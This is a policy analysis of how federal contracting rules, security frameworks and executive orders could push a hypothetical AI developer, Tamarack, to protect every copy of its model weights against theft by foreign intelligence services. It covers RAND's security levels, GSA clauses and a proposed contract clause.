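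Some of these entries depend on Tamarack's own choices and would change if it obtained FedRAMP certification for its shared commercial service, or if an engineer copied a controlled document to the training cluster. The FedRAMP entry for the cluster assumes that the assessor accepts Tamarack's tests of finished models as enough protection against tampering.

### The least protected copy

All three systems hold the same weights, so a thief needs to breach only one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a foreign intelligence agency has a 2 percent chance in a given year of copying the weights from the enclave, 10 percent from the commercial service and 20 percent from the training cluster. If it attacks only the training cluster, its chance of success is 20 percent. If it attacks all three and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting at least one copy is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90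 × 0.80), or about 29.4 percent.

| Situation | Attack on the easiest target | Attack on all three |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 20% | 29.4% |
| Tamarack halves the risk at the enclave, to 1% | 20% | 28.7% |
| Tamarack halves the risk at the cluster, to 10% | 10% | 20.6% |
| Tamarack has no enclave | 20% | 28.0% |

Halving the risk at the enclave barely changes the total risk, while halving it at the cluster cuts the total by about a third. A perfectly secure enclave would still leave Tamarack with the 28 percent risk it faced before it sold anything to the government.

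Real attackers have less information and fewer choices than this. An agency might not know which system is weakest, or its only recruit might work for the cloud company that hosts the enclave. A failed attempt on one system could also alert Tamarack to protect the others. Strongly protecting the enclave therefore helps somewhat against theft, and it would help more if the other two systems improved. If the cluster and the commercial service were both at 1 percent, the enclave, at 2 percent, would be the easiest target.

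The argument also assumes that the copies are equally valuable. The training cluster probably holds Tamarack's next model as well, which makes it a more attractive target. But if the Pentagon fine-tunes a version on Secret data inside the enclave, that version exists nowhere else, so its security depends on the enclave's defenses.

### Customary commercial terms

To protect the original weights, an agency would need a contract term that covers the training cluster. Part 12 of the FAR makes such a term hard to add to an ordinary commercial purchase. The codified rule, *12.301 Solicitation provisions and contract clauses* (2026), is based on a purchasing statute and limits commercial contracts, as far as practicable, to clauses that implement a law or executive order or are consistent with customary commercial practice. Under *12.302 Tailoring of provisions and clauses*, a contracting officer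 needs a waiver to add a term that conflicts with that practice. The waiver request must describe the customary practice and explain why it does not meet the government's needs.

The rewritten part 12 in the *FAR Overhaul* similarly bars officers from adding clauses beyond those it provides for, unless their agency issues a deviation (formal permission to depart from the FAR) or the agency's own FAR supplement calls for the clause. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* lists part 12 among the parts the council now proposes to make permanent.

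A requirement that the seller protect its model weights is unlikely to be a customary term. A bank that buys access to Tamarack's model cares about its own data, the price and whether the service stays online. If a spy copies the weights, the bank's service works as before, so the bank has little reason to ask how Tamarack protects them. A contracting officer looking for a commercial precedent would probably find many clauses about protecting customer data and few, if any, about protecting the model.

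Part 12 also restricts what an agency can find out. Sellers of commercial software generally do not have to provide technical information about it that they don't customarily give the public, and Tamarack could argue that this covers a description of the cluster's defenses. In Washington Technology, Tillipman lists audit rights among the protections that are difficult to secure through commercial purchasing. An agency can ask for more than the standard terms, but the seller has to agree and often wants something in return.

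Paying for the security work is also difficult, because the rewritten rules forbid cost-reimbursement contracts for commercial products and services. An agency can't promise to cover whatever the work turns out to cost, so Tamarack would have to estimate the cost in advance and include it in the price. That would be a large change for a service that companies have been selling to agencies for $1.

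These limits are much tighter for an individual contracting officer than for the government as a whole. Part 12 already allows a clause that encourages contractors to ban text messaging while driving. That clause has little to do with customary software terms, but an executive order supports it, and an order on model security could support a clause in the same way. If the Pentagon implements section 1513 by amending its own supplement, its officers will not need a deviation to use the resulting clause. Part 12 did not apply to the 2025 prototype agreements. Civilian agencies that buy AI as ordinary software have less freedom to add such terms, unless a senior official issues a deviation.

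### A subsidiary in the parent's place

Even a clause covering the original weights may not bind the company that holds them. If Tamarack Federal, the subsidiary that runs the enclave, signs the contract, its parent company can keep the training cluster under its own policies.

Section 1513 has the same weakness. AGORA's text of the statute defines a covered entity as one that makes an agreement with the Pentagon "under which such entity engages in" developing, deploying, storing or hosting the technology. Tamarack Federal would be a covered entity because it hosts the model. The definition does not mention parents or affiliates, so the parent could argue that it has no agreement with the Pentagon. If that argument succeeded, the two "unsettled" entries in the table would be closer to "not covered".

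The agency could ask the parent to guarantee that it and its affiliates will protect every copy. If the developer set up its subsidiary partly to keep government obligations away from the rest of the business, it would resist the guarantee or charge for it. But the agency would at least be bargaining with people who can change the cluster's security, which the subsidiary's staff probably can't.

The agency might also treat the parent as a supplier, since the subsidiary gets the model from the parent. A flow-down clause could then bind the parent as a subcontractor, but only if the clause defines subcontractors broadly enough and a license between the two companies counts as a subcontract.

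### Government versions of a model

Developers often supply the government with a modified model, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov or OpenAI's custom version of ChatGPT. Tamarack would normally make one by fine-tuning its finished commercial model, so most of the government version's ability would come from the original training.

A contract can therefore protect the government's version of a model strictly without protecting most of what a thief wants. Under the first draft of the General Services Administration's AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), the government would have owned any customized model. The contractor would have had to reserve that model for the government's exclusive use, treat it as confidential and delete it when the contract ended. The draft's safeguards covered government data and custom work, but not the "underlying AI System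 and base models", which the vendor would have continued to own.

If terms like these require Tamarack to reserve the customized model for the government, Tamarack also has to store and run it apart from the commercial version. This benefits the agency, because other customers can't use a model trained for the agency's work and Tamarack can't quietly reuse it. But the commercial weights stay on the training cluster with whatever protection they already had.

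Fine-tuning could also weaken the Pentagon's position under section 1513. When the commercial and government copies are identical, the Pentagon can argue that it acquired the same weights that are on the cluster. After even light fine-tuning, Tamarack could reply that the Pentagon acquired a different model. The Pentagon would answer that the statute covers all components involved in developing the acquired system, and that the original weights are the most important component. The Pentagon's reading seems better, but the contract clause would be clearer if it named the base model.

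### Clauses that cover the model

A clause meant to prevent theft could define its scope by the model instead of the network. It would require the developer to protect every copy of the weights supplied under the contract, and of any model they were derived from, wherever the developer or an affiliate stores them. This would cover the training cluster even if it never held government documents. The duty would have to continue after the contract ended, because the model would still be worth stealing.

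Federal agencies have already written one clause about how developers make their models, though its purpose isn't security. A 2025 executive order required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turned this requirement into a contract clause in May. The contractor must "design, configure, operate, and maintain" its AI according to those principles and warrant that it used reasonable processes to develop the system, including selected data sources and tests. It must give advance notice of changes to the model's architecture or training data that are likely to affect the model's answers. On request, it must also describe how testers attacked the model before release.

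If Tamarack accepted this clause, it would owe the department duties about work done on the training cluster. If it failed to comply, the department could withhold payment, suspend the use of particular functions or terminate the contract. The clause has very little on security. It requires documentation of "relevant security controls" and data handling, but sets no standard for storing weights.

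The clause flows down to subcontractors at every tier. If an integrator sold the department a document-search tool that used Tamarack's model, it would have to put the clause in its subcontract with Tamarack, and any company between them would have to pass it on. However, the letter excludes the management and operating contracts under which companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories. It also excludes AI used as a component of national security systems, though it encourages officials to follow it there where practicable. A security clause with the same exclusions would not cover some of the department's most sensitive work.

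Tillipman expects such obligations to spread among suppliers even when the government does not require contractors to pass them on. A prime contractor certifies that it meets its contract's requirements and may be liable if a supplier's failure makes the certification false. It therefore has reason to include terms on incident reporting, audits and data segregation in its subcontracts and in its agreements to use a developer's API. Tamarack could then face federal requirements without signing a federal contract.

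Whether Tamarack would accept them depends on its bargaining position. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a small integrator that buys access on standard terms can't easily make one redesign its training cluster, and may have to use another model or give up the federal work. A large cloud company that hosts Tamarack's commercial service would have more influence, especially if several agencies wanted the same clause. Developers would also find one common standard easier to accept than a different demand from every integrator.

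### GSA's retreat to data

Industry objected when GSA proposed a broad flow-down in an AI clause for its own contracts. The March draft made the prime contractor responsible for any company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system, even if that company was not a subcontractor. GSA then published a revision in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the revision sorted suppliers into four roles, including developer of the language model, and gave each role its own flow-down clause. It also warns that some AI providers have no contract with the government and "may not even know they are supporting a federal contract".

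GSA issued the final clause in the autumn and dropped the four roles. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause took effect on October 19, and prime contractors must pass it on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the model. However, the clause defines a subcontractor as a company that processes, transmits or handles government data. If Tamarack gives its weights to a cloud company and never sees an agency's questions, it falls outside that definition even though it developed the model. Tamarack Federal's parent would too, for the same reason.

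Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia had asked for this kind of limit. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," he wrote in a comment quoted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). This is reasonable for a clause about data, since a developer that never receives the government's documents can't leak them. But the same principle puts duties to protect model weights in the wrong place, because the company that trained the model holds the original copy and may be the only company in the chain that handles no government data.

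Still, the final clause somewhat supports the idea that agencies can override commercial terms. Where it applies, it takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting policies and online terms of service. GSA adopted it as a class deviation, the kind of permission the rewritten part 12 requires for an unlisted clause. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA could use the same procedure for a clause on weights, but it should expect similar opposition, probably from developers that had little to lose under the data rules.

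### Accessibility and government clouds

Even terms limited to government systems could protect the training cluster if developers adopted them throughout their business. Section 508, the law requiring agencies to buy accessible technology, is the usual example of a federal purchasing standard that spread. It spread because vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than two versions. Tillipman adds that vendors had to document how well their products met the standard, and that other public bodies and large companies began to ask for the same documents. Tillipman gives no figures for costs or for how many vendors kept a single version, so the example is better evidence that standards can spread this way than of how strong the effect is.

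In cloud computing, by contrast, Amazon and Microsoft built separate services for government. Amazon opened AWS GovCloud, a region for government customers and others with regulated data, in 2011, and Microsoft built Azure Government. Some of the rules made this necessary. The Pentagon requires physical separation from non-federal customers at IL5 and a dedicated, closed system at IL6, so improving a shared commercial service would not be enough to comply. Google has relied more on software to separate government customers within its ordinary data centers, which suggests that providers save money by sharing where the rules allow it.

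Running two regimes is expensive for an AI company. Tamarack has to buy separate computing hardware for the enclave, some of which sits idle when federal workers go home. It must also test each update twice, keep a second operations team and explain to agencies why their version lacks features that commercial customers have. Merging the enclave with the commercial service would remove many of these costs, at least for unclassified work. It would also extend federal protection to the copy of the weights on the commercial service.

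Merging would not improve the training cluster's security, because the cluster is not a product Tamarack sells in two versions. Applying the federal rules there would add costs without removing any. Suppose Tamarack spends $5 billion a year on research and training, and strict access rules would slow that work by 3 percent. The delay would cost about $150 million a year, and Tamarack would still have to pay for the enclave. These figures are invented, but under any plausible figures, savings on the government service would not cover the cost of securing the cluster.

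Customers are also less likely to spread a standard for protecting weights than one for accessibility. A blind employee can tell whether software works with a screen reader, and a city government that employs that person benefits directly from a better product. Commercial customers can't observe how Tamarack guards its weights, and a theft would do them little harm. They care about their own data, so they could well come to expect the parts of FedRAMP that protect customer information. No similar group of buyers has reason to ask for the parts most useful against theft from the training cluster.

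Under the present rules, then, frontier models resemble cloud computing more than accessible software. The separate services that OpenAI and Anthropic offer agencies support this comparison. OpenAI aims to narrow the gap between its agency services and its commercial products, which is evidence of some convergence, but only between services that customers use.

A clause covering the base model could change this. Building a second enclave to run a model is affordable, but training a second frontier model on a separate, secure cluster would repeat a very expensive process. If Tamarack could sell the Pentagon only models trained under federal security rules, securing its main cluster might be cheaper than duplicating the training. Tamarack would then have the same incentive as the software vendors under Section 508. It would lose that incentive if the clause let it train the model on the ordinary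 cluster and move to a secure one only for final fine-tuning.

Published FedRAMP boundaries would help show whether developers are extending government standards to their commercial services or keeping separate systems. If a developer's next certification covers the service that all its customers use, the standards have spread to at least that service. A shorter delay between commercial and government releases would be weaker evidence, since a company can update two separate systems quickly.

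An inspector would have to compare the training cluster's security before and after a federal requirement took effect. A good candidate is Anthropic's rule that two people must approve sensitive operations on its government service. The Section 508 comparison would be much stronger if Anthropic or another developer applied the same rule to researchers who can copy the original weights, and if its records showed that it did so because of a federal contract. Developers also improve their security after break-ins or to protect their trade secrets, so the timing would matter. The Pentagon could collect this evidence when it implements section 1513, by asking each developer whether it plans to secure its existing cluster or build a separate one for models it sells to the military.

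## Would meeting these standards stop a foreign intelligence service?

If an agency persuaded Tamarack to apply federal security rules to every copy of its weights, including those on the training cluster, Tamarack would become a much harder target, and many criminals would fail to steal the weights. A leading intelligence service that made the theft a priority would probably still have a good chance of succeeding, and none of the federal schemes tests whether a lab could withstand such an attack.

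### The five security levels

RAND developed its security levels in 2024 from interviews with 32 experts and defined each level by the attacker a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, encrypted weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside penetration tests |
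| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, software that lets staff use the weights without reading them |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Physically separate servers, hardware limits on outbound data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, armed guards, nobody working alone |

SL3 mainly changes how staff work with a model. Researchers send it tasks through software that returns results but doesn't let them read the weights file. RAND suggests that only 20 people should be able to copy the weights. If several hundred of Tamarack's researchers can do that now, SL3 would change their daily work considerably.

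At SL4, hardware such as a low-capacity cable limits how much data can leave the servers. RAND suggests a limit of about 5 percent of the weights' size per year, so copying all of them would take about 20 years. But a thief can compress the weights and may need only some of them, so RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is no more than a tenth of the full size, which would take two years to copy. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area of the chip. The developer needs a security team of about 100 people and four layers of defense, each of which should hold even if the other three fail.

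SL5 doubles the number of layers to eight. The developer trains and studies the model on a network with no outside connection, and several people must approve anything that leaves the network. To serve customers, the developer keeps the weights in sealed devices that can answer requests but cannot output the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

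The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are therefore a rough guide to how much protection a set of measures provides.

### Revisions since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with AI companies and security specialists, is drafting a standard for the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft covers sabotage as well as theft, and includes protections for research that could help a rival build a similar model. A later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defines five levels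 for protecting research insights.

The draft puts all model development on an isolated network. That network contains smaller "weight enclaves" (unrelated to Tamarack's government enclave), where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. Current chips don't support the whole design. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of their memory protection, and commercial chip makers don't design this protection to withstand physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still treats hardware-enforced protection of weights as something to be developed.

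Detecting theft has become more practical. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's outputs to move from SL3 toward SL4, so that secretly copying the weights would take days or years instead of minutes or hours. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported a working prototype that checks whether the outputs of its commercial service come from a particular set of weights. Such a check makes it harder to hide stolen data among ordinary answers, but it wouldn't stop an employee from copying the weights directly.

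### What developers say about their own level

Anthropic publicly aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal its weights. That sounds closer to SL3 than to SL4, though the company doesn't describe its aim in those terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry once models can automate AI research or substitute for scarce experts in chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to this unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company used to promise to pause development if it couldn't implement the required safeguards. Anthropic now argues that some of those promises make sense only if competitors match them.

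Other developers have promised less. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo, first author of the RAND study, criticized Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures. OpenAI has since added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU's AI Act, so the criticism of OpenAI may be out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that some developers had made no public security commitments.

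A company's public commitments don't show how it handles weights in practice. In an undated talk, *Security*, Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, although this was becoming less common. A developer that allowed this would fail to meet one of the SL2 measures.

### Federal standards compared with the levels

RAND's benchmarks include NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3 under SL3, FedRAMP High under SL4, and protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information under SL5. Each is only one item on a long list, so a FedRAMP High certification isn't enough to put a system at SL4. RAND does not mention IL6, which covers information only up to Secret, so it falls short of the SL5 item.

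No official conversion exists because the schemes measure different things. Federal assessors check whether a system has the controls that suit the sensitivity of its information. RAND's levels describe which attackers a system can withstand, which no checklist can establish. RAND states that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Thiergart and colleagues may provide a partial conversion. They wrote their draft as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the catalog behind FedRAMP, and plan to map IL6 to SL5 in a later version.

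The table compares the three federal schemes with RAND's SL4 measures, assuming that each scheme covers the system that holds the weights. The SL4 column comes from RAND, and the ratings in the other columns are judgments.

| Measure | SL4 | FedRAMP High | CMMC Level 3 | IL6 hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of weights | Physically separate servers with few connections | Partial: the service may face the internet | Partial: can share a company network | Close: a dedicated, closed system |
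| Outbound data | A hardware limit tied to the size of the weights | Partial: exfiltration controls but no volume limit | Weak: no volume limit | Partial: private circuits but no volume limit |
| Hardware security | Weights encrypted in use, special-purpose hardware for connections | Weak | Weak | Weak: no published rule for weights |
| Insider vetting | Screening like that for nuclear weapons staff | Partial: background screening | Partial: screening by the company | Close: clearances and US citizenship |
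| Physical protection | Guards and electronic systems, no personal devices nearby | Partial: ordinary data center security | Partial: controlled premises | Close: a facility approved for classified work |
| Red-team tests | Attempts to steal the weights, by testers who know foreign intelligence services | Partial: red-team exercises with no set focus on weights | Partial: penetration tests | Partial: independent testing with no set focus on weights |

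IL6 hosting comes closest, particularly on isolation and staff. All three schemes are weakest on outbound data and hardware, where RAND's measures depend on the weights being a very large file that only a chip needs to read. Most government documents are small, and people have to read them, so federal rule-writers had little reason to include such measures.

Vetting matters because states can recruit people. RAND's experts estimated that, at an ordinary technology company with SL1 defenses, a top-priority state operation would have more than an 80 percent chance of getting closer to the weights by bribing an employee or placing a spy among job applicants. A clearance process should lower those odds, but at Tamarack it would cover only the staff who work on the classified system.

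### Breaches of approved systems

A 2023 case shows how a state can get past an approved cloud service. Chinese hackers obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign logins for consumer email accounts. They used it to forge logins, and a flaw in Microsoft's software let the forgeries work on organizations' accounts too. The hackers read email at the State and Commerce departments, which were using a service that FedRAMP had authorized. RAND cites press coverage of the case as an example of an attack through a supplier. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. At that point Microsoft had still not established how the hackers got the key. Because the key belonged to a consumer product, an assessor of the government service might never have asked about it.

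Closed networks have also failed. In 2008, malware called Agent.btz spread to classified US military networks after someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, disclosed in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put the malware on the drive. Security clearances don't rule out betrayal either. Ana Montes spied for Cuba for years while working as a cleared analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

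None of these attackers took model weights, and the cases don't show how many other attacks the same defenses stopped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. (The Meta and Mistral cases that RAND counted were leaks.) The lack of documented thefts is only weak reassurance, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

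### Proposals for a higher standard

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), by another RAND team, contains the most developed proposal for using procurement. It studies seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, and outlines several options for AI. Under one option, the White House budget office would issue guidance, the FAR would make it binding, and an AI extension of FedRAMP would authorize developers for federal use. Developers would qualify for a High, Medium or Low tier by adopting secure design practices and passing an outside audit.

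Mitch and colleagues rate the procurement option "medium" for security, likely compliance and limiting the burden on industry. They rate standards under a new statute "high" for security and likely compliance, but "low" for limiting the burden. Their main worry about the procurement option is that strict requirements might drive developers away. Its tiers would also depend partly on the sensitivity of the government's data, which could recreate FedRAMP's main weakness for protecting weights. Of their three compliance regimes, only the statutory one explicitly requires resistance to state attackers.

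Nevo proposes a national effort of two to three years to develop the tools for SL5. The government would build highly secure data centers, beginning with small pilots that run models but don't train them. NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with employee credentials and previously unknown software flaws. The government could later require companies to adopt the results or offer them incentives to do so, and procurement would be one way to put the tools into use.

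Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities cost tens of billions of dollars. The four 2025 defense agreements had combined ceilings of $800 million, so contracts of that size could not pay for even one such facility. They could pay for much of SL4, such as a larger security team and limits on outbound data, although RAND does not estimate the cost of the whole level.

Of the requirements already in law, Section 1513 of the 2026 defense act comes closest to requiring security against foreign states, because the strictest tier of its security framework must resemble the protection of national security systems. According to AGORA's summary, the act also encourages the Pentagon to work with companies and academics on the framework. The Pentagon could draw on the SL5 draft. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but that doesn't commit either company to following it.

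### What a contract clause would need

A contract clause meant to stop a state attacker would have to specify which weights it covers, what kind of attacker they must be protected against and how to test that protection. The table gives possible terms for Tamarack, with illustrative dates.

| Element | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Covered weights | Every copy of the supplied model and its base model, and any more capable model that Tamarack trains during the contract |
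| Attacker | Standard operations by leading state services (SL4), with preparation for SL5 |
| Test | An approved team with employee credentials tries to copy the weights |
| Deadline | Six months to limit who can copy the weights, two years for separate servers and hardware limits |
| Government help | Threat briefings, skilled testers and vetting of staff who can reach the weights |

Covering future models would close a gap in section 1513, which applies only to systems the Pentagon has acquired. The agency would also need a say in when the stricter level applies. The SL5 draft lets each organization decide which models are capable enough to need SL5 protection, and a developer under commercial pressure might set that threshold too high.

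RAND's SL4 benchmark offers a useful model for the test. Testers start inside the secure environment and look for ways to get information out, while a program placed there keeps trying to contact the internet. This comes closer to measuring resistance to theft than a review of Tamarack's paperwork would. But commercial testers can't fully imitate a foreign service, and their failure would not prove that a better-equipped attacker would also fail. The contract would also have to specify who sees the results and what happens if Tamarack fails the test.

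Deadlines should reflect how long each measure takes. Tamarack could cut the number of people with copying rights within months. Thiergart and colleagues warn that new security features in chips take years to develop, so a developer has to involve its chip suppliers early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also projects that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years.

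Government help would matter most for vetting. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against the strongest states, and suggest involving the government through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal authority. A classified contract alone would not be enough, since most people on Tamarack's training cluster would not qualify for clearances. The agency could offer briefings and testers under existing arrangements, but vetting the whole research staff might require changing the rules.

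### Security at commercial speed

Developers can object that SL5 would make them too slow to compete. The draft standard bans interactive coding inside the weight enclaves, so researchers there would need to have their code tested and signed before trying even a quick change. Large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues admit may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed its work on extreme security to concentrate on hardening its existing systems. It doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

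Nevo replies that the country should develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them. The SL5 Task Force similarly wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. This would avoid most of the delay to research until the risk seemed to justify it. However, tightening security later would not recover weights that had already been stolen, and the people making the decision might not know that a theft had occurred.

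Anthropic's later work somewhat weakens the objection. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and run workloads in it to measure how much the security reduced productivity. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. But it published no figure for the productivity loss, and it had given physical security less attention, so the prototype does not show that a developer can train a frontier model at SL5 without falling behind.

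The cost may also depend on how a model is used. The SL5 draft is mainly for companies close to automating AI research, whose best models might earn more from internal work than from customers. If Tamarack used such a model only internally, it could keep the model on an isolated network without losing a commercial service. If it also sold access, the commercial copy would remain the easier target unless it ran on the sealed devices that RAND described.

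SL4 is a more realistic demand for a contract signed in 2026, though it would slow researchers. RAND suggests that well-designed software for using the weights could reduce the slowdown considerably. An agency could require the SL4 measures and pay separately for early work on SL5, such as designing a secure building or negotiating with chip makers. Tamarack would still worry about rivals that don't sell to the government and could keep working at full speed.

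## How can a voluntary federal framework become a condition of sale?

If one agency asked Tamarack for SL4 measures, Tamarack could object that no agency had asked its rivals for the same. A government-wide requirement would weaken that objection. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary federal review of the most capable AI models. Later that month, Tillipman argued that agencies could make such a review compulsory through how they buy AI. They could do the same with voluntary measures to protect model weights.

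### From statute to single contract

Tillipman describes three routes from a voluntary framework to a requirement, which differ in how much formal authority they need.

Congress can write a purchasing standard into law, as it did for accessible technology in Section 508. A later administration can't withdraw such a standard on its own. Section 1513 of the 2026 defense act is a law of this kind, but the frontier-model review is not established by statute.

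The president can issue an executive order. The White House budget office then turns the order into guidance, and agencies turn that guidance into contract clauses. The July 2025 order on ideologically neutral AI followed this process, and by May 2026 the Department of Energy had made compliance "material" to a company's eligibility for award and payment. Agencies can also use deviations and interim guidance until the formal regulations are updated.

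**Agencies can set terms contract by contract.** An agency can reward participation in the review when it compares bids. Before making an award, a contracting officer must also decide whether the bidder is "responsible", meaning able and fit to perform the contract. Tillipman thinks officers could consider participation in that decision too, where it bears on security or performance. A prime contractor might also require its suppliers to participate. This route would be the hardest for outsiders to track, because the terms would be scattered across thousands of solicitations and contracts.

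### How an advantage becomes a requirement

A buyer can use a standard as a pass/fail condition, which excludes every bidder that doesn't meet it, or as an evaluation advantage, which improves the rating of bidders that meet it without excluding the others. Tillipman thinks the advantage is often more powerful at first, because companies change their behavior before anyone announces a mandate.

Suppose an agency awards up to 90 points for quality and price and another 10 for taking part in the federal review. One bidder, Tamarack, declines the review and scores 82. A rival scores 76 on quality and price, receives the extra 10 and wins with 86. Tamarack will probably take part next time. Once every serious bidder does, the 10 points no longer separate them, and the agency can make participation compulsory without losing any of them. Agencies often use descriptive ratings instead of points,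 but the incentive is similar.

Agencies also have a practical reason to rely on a central review, since few could judge a frontier model themselves. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models under voluntary agreements since 2024, when its predecessor signed the first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements. In March it agreed to support model evaluation on USAi, GSA's platform for testing and adopting AI. A developer that has completed a government review can cite it in a bid even if the solicitation doesn't require one.

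An agency could award the same 10 points for limiting who can copy a model's weights. But giving government testers early access takes a developer some staff time and perhaps a few weeks, whereas the SL4 measures would be expensive and slow its researchers. Tamarack might prefer to give up the points, especially on a small contract. If its rivals did the same, the agency could not make the measures compulsory without losing most of its bidders.

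### FedRAMP and CMMC as precedents

FedRAMP is one of Tillipman's two examples of federal frameworks that became binding over time. It began as White House guidance in December 2011 and became statute in December 2022, but it was a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies well before then.

CMMC, which goes back to a November 2010 executive order on controlled unclassified information, developed more slowly. The Pentagon began putting CMMC levels into contracts fifteen years after the order and has since paused part of the rollout. Tillipman acknowledges that industry narrowed the scheme and delayed it for years, but argues that contractors usually fight over the terms rather than stop selling to the government.

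These cases show that guidance can become a requirement, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. Both programs protect the government's own information, which agencies already had a legal duty to secure. Outside section 1513, agencies have no comparable duty to protect a developer's weights. Some voluntary frameworks also stay voluntary. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would invest in safeguards against cyberattacks and insiders to protect unreleased model weights. Three years later, that promise had not become a standard term in federal contracts.

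### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides whether a model passes the threshold to become a "covered frontier model".

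The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, Tamarack could ask whether a model in development was likely to be covered. If so, it could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose which partners would get it early. According to Tillipman, a draft had allowed 90 days. Objections from technology leaders reportedly led the White House to cancel a signing ceremony, after which it shortened the period. Within days of the signing, OpenAI said it would take part.

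The order also states that its section on the review does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This disclaimer does not mention purchasing. If an agency refused to buy models that had skipped the review, Tamarack could still release its model and sell it to everyone else. The agency would be using its ordinary power to choose what it buys rather than any power from the order.

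However, such a condition would do little to protect weights, because the review measures whether a model can help someone break into computers and does not cover the developer's own security.

Under the order's security terms for the review, officials must accept appropriate requirements on the government's access, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. They don't need a copy of the weights if they test the model through Tamarack's own service. Running it on classified machines would mean guarding another copy of a model that may not be on the market yet. Tillipman counts security among the risks of giving one institution early access to every covered model, and proposes spreading the testing among accredited assessors. That would avoid a single point of failure but give more organizations access to unreleased models.

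Tillipman objects mainly to the threshold being secret. Companies, courts and Congress could find it hard to challenge a designation even if contracts depended on it. Tillipman accepts that test questions and attack methods should stay confidential, but wants CAISI to publish the standard itself, with the NSA contributing classified details separately. A standard for protecting weights would have to be at least as open to developers, because Tamarack can't install safeguards without knowing what they are.

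### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, deals with procurement more directly than the order does. It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security roles. Its main purpose is to speed up the use of AI, and it directs them to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors quickly.

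**Protection against shut-off.** Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that military or intelligence missions depend on. Nobody may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The policy followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year.

How agencies carry out this policy could affect the security of weights. Tamarack could promise not to switch off the service, but it would still be technically able to. To remove that ability, the agency could keep a copy of the weights on servers that Tamarack can't reach. There would then be another copy to protect, and Tamarack couldn't monitor it or quickly fix a flaw in the software around it. But the policy also covers adversaries. An agency that took this seriously would have to defend the system against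 sabotage, and some of those defenses would also make theft harder.

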